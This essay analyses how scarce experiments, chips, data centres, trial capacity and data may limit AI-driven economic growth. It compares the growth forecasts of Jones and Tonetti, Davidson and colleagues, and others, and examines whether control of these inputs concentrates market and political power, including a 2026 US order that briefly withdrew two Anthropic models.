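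Chips also need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre in September, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Local residents increasingly object to such projects. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centres. They sided against the data centres almost everywhere, according to CNBC's count, reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

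These votes are unlikely to stop growth by themselves. A developer that loses in one town can build in another, and researchers can use a chip remotely from almost anywhere. But each move takes time, and sites with enough electricity are limited. If opposition spreads to whole states, owners of data centres that already have permission would gain, much as homeowners gain when a city stops new construction.

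### Which limits are temporary

A limit is temporary if spending money removes it within a few years. By that standard, the chip shortage and any shortage of simple laboratory tests should be temporary, although demand could outrun supply for a while. The table lists the limits roughly from easiest to hardest to remove.

| What is scarce | What sets the limit | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard laboratory tests | Money | More robots |
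| Advanced chips | Factories | New production lines |
| People who can run functional tests | Training | More technicians, better instructions |
| Research monkeys | Biology | Several years of breeding |
| Data centre sites | Land and local law | Other locations, cheaper power for residents |
| Permissions and contracts for trials | Law and administration | Simpler rules |
| Patients who qualify for a trial | Biology | Fewer, better-chosen drugs |
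| Time to see whether patients benefit | Biology | Early signs that predict later health |

Legal limits are the hardest to forecast, because a government could remove one in a year or leave it in place for decades. Biological limits are more predictable, but some can also change. If a blood test after three months reliably predicted survival after five years, a cancer trial could finish much sooner. But researchers would first need trials lasting years to show that the test predicts survival.

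Although patients are in short supply, they rarely charge what their participation is worth to a drug company. Hospitals and trial networks that can recruit them quickly are in a better position to charge for it.

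## What limits on experiments imply for growth forecasts

Forecasts of how AI will affect economic growth range from a slight acceleration over the next fifty years to an explosion within six. Forecasters on both sides accept that scarce work can hold back everything else, and they differ mainly on how soon machines will take it over. In their models, an experiment is one more task that output depends on, so a clinical trial slows growth like any other job that machines can't yet do.

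### Why growth stayed steady while machines improved

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers changed how people lived, but none changed this rate, as Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Many of these inventions also automated part of research, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of his essay. Growth might have slowed without inventions this important, and AI may likewise only keep it at the same rate.

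The simplest model of automation can't explain such steady growth. Aghion and colleagues start from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Long-run growth in output per worker is then:

g / (1 − α)

Here g is the growth rate of technology in general and α is the share of tasks that machines do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that α in American private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If growth was 2 percent in 1950, Zeira's formula gives 7 percent in 2023.

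Aghion and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so growth and income shares can stay steady even as machines take over more tasks. Likewise, if new ideas depend on many research tasks that can't easily replace one another, AI can automate nearly all of them without making growth explode.

### What free cognition would add to output

How much would output rise if some tasks became free and unlimited? Jones and Tonetti derive the answer from the same kind of formula. Output rises by a factor of:

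(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of income those tasks earn now, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the factor is 1/(1 − s), and it is smaller when σ is lower. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent.

| Share of income that free tasks earned | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
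|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and assume that cognitive work earns about a third of national income. Under those assumptions, making all cognitive work free would enlarge the economy by less than a fifth. In an essay, Charles Jones assumes that cognitive work accounts for half of all inputs and still finds a gain of only 19 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

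These limits assume that nobody does more of the remaining work, as in the last column of the earlier table on research. But people whose cognitive work AI took over would probably look for other jobs. If they make up half of the workforce and do the remaining human tasks as well as the people already doing them, output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19 at an elasticity of 0.3.

Whether such gains count as modest depends on how long they take. A 19 percent gain over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth, nearly doubling it. Conversable Economist expects changes of this size to take a few decades, which would make them much harder to notice.

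The table also shows why early growth figures may reveal little about later growth. At an elasticity of 0.3, making 95 percent of the economy free raises output less than fourfold. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, also finds that growth arrives later when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. It nevertheless concludes that bottlenecks are unlikely to prevent explosive growth if machines can eventually do everything.

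### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

The limit above describes a one-time gain. To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which new ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks, including research tasks.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines can both do a task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. It switches to the machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and people hardly do. They note that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than one was in 1950. They estimate that in American private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

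They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had still improved as fast as they really did. About 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. By 2023, the machines would have been so good at their tasks, and those tasks so cheap, that almost no income would have gone to capital.

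This is a strong argument that the spread of automation matters more than perfecting what machines already do. The 87 percent is much less secure. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate the decade in which firms automated them, which they call their "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that a lot of growth would have been lost.

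They run two simulations of the future. In both, ideas get harder to find, so once the stock of ideas doubles, the same rate of progress takes eight times as much research.

- If machines improve as they have in private business as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Around 2060 the model breaks down because income becomes infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people.

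These numbers come from version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, and the results have changed over time. In the January version, freezing automation removed essentially all productivity growth, and income in 2060 was 19 percent above trend. In slides that Charles Jones presented on 1 May, growth in the fast simulation was 13 percent in 2040, but the results of the slow simulation had hardly changed.

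Even the slow simulation eventually leads to very fast growth. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between ideas, machines and output in a single number, Φ (phi). If Φ is below one and the population grows at a rate n, long-run growth in income per person is:

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

In the slow simulation Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 percent, which gives growth of 19 percent a year. If Φ were 0.9, growth would be 9 percent, and if Φ were above one, growth would explode. A rate of automation only slightly higher than ChatGPT's estimate would raise Φ above one. We therefore can't tell from the model whether growth will eventually explode if past trends continue. The model does suggest that an explosion would take a very long time, because growth accelerates slowly when Φ is close to one.

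This model includes experiments only indirectly, and it assumes that more research spending immediately produces more ideas. That is a reasonable simplification for software but a poor one for medicine, so even the slow simulation may be too optimistic about research that depends on long trials.

### How growth could explode despite bottlenecks

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a very different forecast. In their model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, so better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

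As a simplified example, suppose that each time technology improves by 1 percent, maintaining the same rate of progress takes 1.5 percent more research effort. The improvement also makes AI researchers better, which adds 1 percent to research effort, and makes the economy larger, which pays for another 0.7 percent. Neither feedback loop is enough alone, but together they add 1.7 percent, so each improvement comes a little faster than the last.

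How soon this becomes an explosion depends on how fast technology is already improving. If k is the surplus (0.2 in this example) and g is the current growth rate, the time until growth becomes infinite is:

1 / (k × g)

At a growth rate of 2 percent a year, the explosion comes after 250 years. But AI developers have been roughly tripling the efficiency of training every year, a continuous growth rate of about 110 percent. At that rate, with the same surplus, the explosion comes after about four and a half years. Forecasters who start from AI software can therefore expect an explosion soon, even if it looks centuries away to those who start from the whole economy.

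Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth explodes within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over tasks fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti's model helps explain why speed matters so much. If the income shares of people and machines stay constant, and people don't get better at their own tasks, output per person grows at a rate of about:

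x / (1 − σ)

Here x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent and an elasticity of 0.3, growth is about 2.4 percent a year. Each time machines take over half of the remaining tasks, output can rise about 2.7-fold, because people concentrate on half as many tasks. If that takes 40 years, growth is much like past growth, but if it takes three, output per person grows by about 39 percent a year.

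The six-year forecast is still hard to reconcile with what is known about experiments. Many of the drugs that AI designed at the start would still be in trials when growth exploded, so that growth would have to come from software, chips, robots and other products that developers can test faster. This is possible, since most of the economy doesn't need clinical trials, but medicine would be one of the last fields to benefit.

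### Criticisms of the slow forecast

The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because it expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to do better than people by about 2030 at any such task that growth depends on, after which things like energy would limit growth.

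With an elasticity of 0.2, which the blog cites from a later version of the paper, the formula above gives 30 percent growth only if machines take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, more than ten times the historical rate. General-purpose robots could make this possible, because one design could do thousands of jobs. But the forecast depends almost entirely on when such robots arrive, and robots still can't do some of the laboratory work that chemists do by hand.

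The blog post is right that the historical data can't settle this, since most of the series end between 2017 and 2023. It is less convincing when it attributes the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model almost entirely to the low elasticity. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 while keeping the rate of automation at 1.7 percent lifts growth only from 2.4 to 3.4 percent. The rate of automation makes a larger difference, and the rest of the post's argument concentrates on it.

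Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, looks at how Jones and Tonetti model ideas. In their model, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same way, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever limits them most. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than the rest of the economy. Finally, Jones and Tonetti assume that discovery will work as it did in the past, although AI might help researchers combine earlier findings or choose better experiments.

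Drug research shows why the incentive to fix bottlenecks may not be enough. Companies mostly try to remove the bottlenecks they can profit from removing, and, as Scannell explained, the inventor of a better test would keep little of its value.

Coey also suggests that AI may help people with the remaining tasks instead of replacing them. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, so in their model better computers never help people with tasks that aren't automated. This is a serious omission for research, where a physician who uses AI to find eligible patients still runs the trial, but faster. TasteVal's results suggest that better reasoning can also reduce the number of tests, which the model doesn't allow for either.

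Coey admits that suggesting changes to a model is much easier than building a new one. All of his changes would probably speed up growth, but nobody knows by how much.

### What AI can do and what the economy produces

Many arguments about growth confuse forecasts of when AI will be able to do certain work with forecasts of how much more the economy will then produce. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes the first kind of forecast. One of its milestones is the point at which an AI developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

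In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down a great deal. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

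Someone could accept all of this and still expect output to grow slowly. If AI does all cognitive work in 2028 but no physical work, the limit above still applies, and output eventually rises by perhaps 19 to 50 percent. That gain would also take time. Charles Jones mentions self-driving cars in his slides, and they are still spreading more than 20 years after a driverless-car race in 2005. An AI that is better than every biologist in 2027 would have to wait until the 2030s for many of its trial results.

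Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' growth forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because of how fast they expect AI to improve. New benchmark results will therefore do little to narrow the disagreement, but evidence on how quickly firms replace scarce physical work would help more.

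### How much growth comes from research

Limits on experiments would matter less for growth if most growth came from sources other than research, as Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues it does. R&D funded by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, or about 0.4 points with publicly funded research included. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year over the same period, so research explains only around a fifth of the growth. Half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of known methods.

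Employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Epoch AI therefore expects AI developers to earn most of their money from AI that does ordinary work. Chip owners benefit because they can sell computing power to banks and shops even if laboratory work limits how much of it research can use.

Epoch AI adds that research jobs are harder to automate than they seem. It classified 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples and writing grant applications, and judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. By the time AI can do a whole research job, it should already be able to do most ordinary jobs, so broad automation would come first.

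Mathematics has not followed this order. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, while people still did most ordinary jobs. Medical research still fits Epoch AI's argument well. The estimate of research's contribution is also probably too low if firms benefit from discoveries not counted as theirs. But Epoch AI reports that even under much more generous assumptions, research spending is only about half as important to output as labour.

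Research also matters because output misses some of its value. A cure that gives people ten more healthy years could be worth far more to them than it adds to national income. Conversable Economist suggests that health gains from AI could matter more than faster growth. Limits on clinical trials could therefore deprive the public of large benefits while hardly affecting growth forecasts.

Ideas may not be what limits growth. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. They concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. Teresa Fort, Goldschlag and their colleagues reached a different conclusion from more than four decades of data on American firms, as Goldschlag and Ozimek describe in an article for the Economic Innovation Group.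 Fort's team examined the two steps from research to growth separately and found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as they used to, and still turn ideas into growth about as well as before.

According to Fort and her colleagues, the change was in the growth that all firms share, whatever their ideas. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest possible causes, including an ageing population, rules that protect large companies and a slower spread of new methods from the best firms to the rest. If they are right, millions of AI researchers could produce far more ideas without making growth much faster.

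I would not read this as clear support for the slow forecast, though.

Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get much harder to find, based on work by Bloom and his colleagues. If Fort and her colleagues are right, that assumption is too pessimistic, and research could speed up more than Jones and Tonetti's model predicts. But the stable link Fort and her colleagues find between ideas and the growth of single firms may not hold for the whole economy, because an idea can help one firm grow by taking customers from another. Rivals' ideas might even cause some of the drag that all firms share.

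### Income shares as an early test

Growth rates will be slow to show which forecast is right. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, the results look the same for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or must leave 3 percent to people. Incomes may reveal more, because scarce work should become expensive long before the scarcity stops growth. Charles Jones similarly argues in his slides that weak links are the source of scarcity, so they earn high returns.

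Computers provide one such test. Their share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, as firms found new uses for them. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though firms have far more computing power, because computers got cheaper faster than they took over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti take this decline as evidence that the elasticity of substitution is below one.

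The forecasts imply different patterns for AI:

| What to measure | If scarce work limits growth for decades | If machines soon take over scarce work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of national income | Rises for a while, then falls | Keeps rising |
| Labour's share of national income | Stays roughly constant | Falls towards zero |
| Share of research spending on experiments that people run | Rises | Falls |
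| Price of the same animal study, relative to cognition | Keeps rising | Falls back once machines can replace it |

The division of research budgets is a better guide than the price of experiments, which can rise under either forecast. If researchers come to use ten times as much cognition per experiment and the elasticity is 0.5, the price of an experiment relative to cognition rises 100-fold, and spending on experiments rises tenfold relative to spending on cognition. If the elasticity is 2, the relative price still rises about threefold, but relative spending on experiments falls to about a third of its earlier level.

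If Epoch AI is right, labour's share should instead fall in many ordinary industries before medical research speeds up, and most of the income from AI should come from outside research. If Goldschlag and Ozimek are right that new methods spread too slowly, the clearest sign would be a widening gap between leading firms and the rest. Leading firms would then earn more from AI's ideas than laboratory owners would, because ideas would be harder to use than to test.

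Spending on AI is now growing very fast while each unit of cognition gets cheaper, which fits the fast forecast. But spending on computers also grew quickly in the late 1990s, before their share of income fell by almost a third. Some of today's spending is also rent on scarce chips, and that rent would shrink if production caught up with demand. If computing's share of income keeps rising after chip rental prices start to fall, the slow forecast will be much harder to defend.

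## Whether control of scarce research inputs concentrates power

A few owners of chips, data or laboratories could receive much of the income from AI whether or not growth speeds up. That would make them rich, but it wouldn't automatically let them set prices or influence laws. Two companies produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, as Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), but this adds very little to inequality or anyone's political influence.

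### From income to power

Income is concentrated when a few people receive much of it. Market power is a seller's ability to charge well above cost without losing most customers to rivals. Political power is the ability to change what governments do or what other people may do. A pension fund that owned 1 percent of every chip company would have a large income but no say over who gets chips.

An input that earns income also gives its owner market power if few others own it and nobody can reproduce it quickly. Market power leads to political power if the owner can also withhold something that a government or much of the public needs. Money can also buy influence more directly. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power.

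An owner can have this power without earning much. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a small price rise affects the total as follows:

percentage change in cost = θ × percentage change in the input's price

An input's share of income matters a lot for rent, but it is a poor guide to its owner's power. If a safety test accounts for 1 percent of the cost of developing a drug, doubling the test's price raises that cost by 1 percent. But if the only laboratory that can run the test refuses, development stops. Akimitsu gives the example of gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. China, which produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, began requiring export licences for it in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

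### Who owns each input

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with four equal firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800.

According to Akimitsu's figures for July 2026, the market concentration index is about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models and 1,410 for cloud computing. It rises to 4,174 for the fast memory in AI chips and 8,100 for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors, where TSMC has about 90 percent of the market. It reaches 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, because only ASML makes them. One firm supplies about 86 percent of AI chips. According to DRAMeXchange, TSMC earned 72.5 percent of the revenue of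 the ten largest contract chip makers in the second quarter of 2026.

The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models. Its users are probably less tied to one developer than most, so the true index may be higher. Still, the chip industry is far more concentrated than AI development, which gets most of the public attention.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share of the computing power sold since 2022 at about 25 percent. If the other four companies split the rest of the 71 percent equally, the five together add only about 1,150 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of percentage shares. If we count countries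 instead of companies, the American share alone adds more than 5,000. Ownership is therefore much more concentrated by country than by company, and the US government has authority over all five companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest independent AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million. They rent most of this capacity from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and Google develops competing models.

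Trial networks have many more owners. In *Clinical Trial Services Market*, the market-research firm MarketsandMarkets estimates that the five largest companies running trials for drug developers hold just over 35 percent of the market, and the top ten hold 45 to 50 percent. If the five are about equal in size, the index is only 300 to 400. But the industry is consolidating. Thermo Fisher bought the trial company PPD for $17.4 billion and then, in 2026, the trial-data provider Clario for almost $8.9 billion, IntuitionLabs reports. A company with few rivals in one specialised kind of trial could also have market power that the overall figures don't show.

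Reliable figures on who owns laboratories and private data are lacking, so only the other two conditions can be applied to them. If a standard laboratory refuses a customer, the customer can go to another, but nobody can quickly replace decades of patient records.

| Input | Few owners? | Slow to replace? | Can owners refuse access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, at several steps | Yes, years | Yes, and so can governments |
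| Data centres | Several companies, mostly American | Yes, where electricity is short | Yes, immediately and from a distance |
| Trial networks | No, except in some specialities | Yes, years | Yes, but most customers have alternatives |
| Standard laboratories | Probably not | No, months | Yes, with little effect |
| Patient records | Often one owner per collection | Yes, years | Yes, by not selling |

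Chips most clearly meet all three conditions. Patient records come next, though a rival may be able to use another collection. Their need for electricity makes data centres harder to replace, because a typical new American power plant now waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu's figures.

### The case that ownership will become power

Trammell and Patel think the French economist Thomas Piketty was mostly wrong about the past when he argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Machines needed workers, so when the rich bought more machines, each machine earned less and wages rose. If AI and robots can replace workers, this check on inequality disappears and the owners of capital eventually receive almost all income.

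Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to 0.75, the same as wealth inequality. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to exceed 0.75, because poorer households' wealth is largely in houses, which would gain little from automation. Large investors also have better access to private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

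Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to limit inequality. Costly experiments bear on the first claim. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that labour's share need not fall to zero, and might even rise, as long as research and production still need people in laboratories and hospitals. Their forecast applies fully only once machines can run the experiments too.

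The economist Maximilian Kasy argues in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) that every AI system pursues a measurable objective, and that whoever controls data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses that objective. He calls these inputs the means of prediction. In his view the main conflicts over AI are between people who want different objectives, so a system that does exactly what its owner intended can still harm others.

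Whoever pays for a trial chooses its question. Among trials that started in 2023, 32.3 percent of those funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were about mental health, compared with 7.8 percent of those funded by industry, according to *Characteristics of interventional clinical trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, 2018–2023*. Cancer made up a larger share of industry's trials. Part of the difference is deliberate, since public funders try to cover what companies neglect. The difference still suggests that if companies controlled all trial capacity, patients with some diseases would wait longer for treatments, even if no company charged an excessive price.

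Kasy's argument is weaker in fields where no one can collect enough data to dominate. He thinks reliable predictions from human genes alone might require data from more people than are alive. If so, a company with the largest genetic database wouldn't control genetics and would still depend on whoever can run the experiments.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) worry about what happens to people whose work nobody needs. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten the power of those in charge. A government that gets its income from AI companies, as some governments get it from oil, has less reason to pay for schools or listen to complaints. An AI-rich state might also need fewer soldiers and officials, which oil-rich states can't do without.

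Oil states show both how this could happen and how a country might avoid it. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, put the money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

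Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. They attribute Oman's welfare spending to the threat of revolt, and expect surveillance and drones to weaken that threat. The same income led to very different results, which makes existing institutions look more important than rent itself and supports a narrower claim than the name "curse" suggests. Drago and Laine also suggest watching whether governments come to depend on AI companies for revenue. Corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

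### Why control may stay divided

Many more places run experiments than make chips. Academic and other public bodies sponsored 78.9 percent of the trials that *Clinical trials in depression* found in European and American registries, and industry sponsored 19.1 percent. Even among drug trials, public bodies sponsored the majority.

Depression is a favourable example. According to *The Current Landscape of Clinical Trials*, industry is the main source of trial funding overall. *Global seroprevalence of neutralizing and total antibodies against AAV vectors* counted 222 trials of therapies that use a virus called AAV to carry genes into cells. Industry sponsored 74.8 percent of them, though the most active sponsor ran only 10. The trials were more concentrated by country, with 58.1 percent in the United States and 24.8 percent in China. As with computing power, there are many organisations,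 but most are subject to one of a few governments.

Several owners can also check one another if they sell the same input. Suppose a research group needs one input, five companies sell it, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 1 in 100,000. If the group instead needs five different inputs, each sold by only one of the companies, it needs all five to agree, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Having five owners of different inputs divides the income and control, but it makes research easier to block.

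Large buyers can sometimes resist a dominant seller in ways that a university laboratory wanting a few hundred chips cannot. About three quarters of Google's AI computing power comes from chips it designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do. Nvidia gets about half of its data-centre revenue from four or five customers, according to Epoch AI, so it has good reason to keep them happy.

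Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy than their forecast of inequality might suggest. They think people can have real power because production needs them or because they could do great damage, and that the power to do damage could remain widespread after automation. This is a grim basis for political equality, as they partly recognise. Clinical trials give people a more peaceful source of influence, because a drug company can't test its product without thousands of patients who agree to take part, however few employees it needs.

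Slow physical work may give governments time to act. In Jones and Tonetti's model, explosive growth is about 75 years away, and Princeton (2026), summarizing their work, notes that people could use this time to deal with inequality and political economy. I put limited weight on this because ownership can become concentrated long before growth takes off. The five largest owners of computing power increased their share by eight percentage points in less than two years.

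### How weak links can speed up harm

A shortage of experiments may delay cures but not attacks. Charles Jones warns that the weak links that slow the benefits of AI may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Kremer's O-ring model explains why harm from AI could come before the benefits. Suppose a hospital depends on ten systems, each working at a quality of 0.9. If AI makes one system perfect, the hospital's output rises by 11 percent, but if an attacker uses AI to shut one down, output falls to zero. The benefits therefore require progress on most of the systems, while an attacker needs to break only one. The model exaggerates the damage, since a real hospital has backups.

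An owner who refuses to supply an essential input does the same kind of damage as someone who attacks it. But refusal and misuse call for opposite responses, because spreading a powerful AI model among many owners makes refusal less harmful while giving more people the chance to misuse it. Governments that worry about misuse therefore have a reason to keep the model with a few owners, which makes each of them more powerful, and to become gatekeepers themselves.

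### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no quick way to separate foreign nationals from other users, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

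Officials feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders had little way to judge because the government hadn't published the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026).

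On 26 June the department exempted some trusted organisations from the restriction on Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable was available worldwide again by 1 July. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release in return for a calmer relationship. An executive order had made such testing voluntary ten days before the withdrawal.

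The government could do this without owning a chip or a share in the company. Its legal grounds were new. Mayer Brown points out that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the responsible bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

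The withdrawal also shows that such a veto is weaker when researchers have alternatives. Anthropic's other models stayed available and rivals kept selling theirs, so a research group could switch, with some difficulty. A similar order covering all advanced chips would leave the group far fewer alternatives. An order is also harder to enforce against open-weight models, since people who have downloaded a copy can keep running it.

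### What each remedy would reach

Competition law can stop a merger or prevent a dominant company from shutting out rivals. European authorities already see control over access to computing power, cloud services, data and distribution as a possible way to shut out rivals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The law covers American cloud companies, AI developers that buy laboratories, and mergers between trial companies. As in Cournot's example, a developer that buys a scarce laboratory may charge less for designs and tests together than separate companies would, but it could also refuse to run tests for its competitors. A regulator could allow the purchase on condition that the laboratory serves everyone on the same terms, which would keep the lower price and prevent such refusals.

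Competition law works less well against the tightest bottlenecks because, as Akimitsu points out, they are largely under foreign or state control, where American authorities can't break up a company or force it to sell. He recommends building capacity instead. Gallium, for instance, is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so China's dominance comes from its refineries rather than its geology. New refineries elsewhere would weaken China's ability to block supply, even if they never made a profit.

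For data, there is a choice between two remedies that push its price in opposite directions. Sharing data, as Eli Lilly does in a limited way through TuneLab, lowers the rent any one owner can charge. Collective bargaining would raise the price and give the money to more people. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that individual researchers, writers and others can't earn much from information because anyone can copy it. They want trusted organisations to negotiate payment and permitted uses with AI companies on behalf of whole groups. Governments would have to make clear that such bargaining doesn't break competition law.

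For trials, a patients' organisation could use such bargaining to demand that companies publish failed results or charge less for the resulting drug. It would have the most influence over records that don't exist yet, because a company that already has the data can ignore it. But every such organisation becomes another owner who can refuse, and a study that needs the consent of five of them has the same problem as one that needs five different inputs. Vincent and colleagues accept some friction in exchange for spreading power. That seems reasonable for commercial AI training, but for medical research I would want an exception or a standard licence.

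Public computing power would mainly help researchers check companies' claims. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that scientists may be formally free to study the most advanced models but lack the computing power to reproduce or challenge claims about them. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a public cluster with 1 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would cost about $380 million a year. Cloud companies and AI developers couldn't refuse researchers access to it, but the public would still pay Nvidia's margin. A site could also be hard to find where residents vote against data centres.

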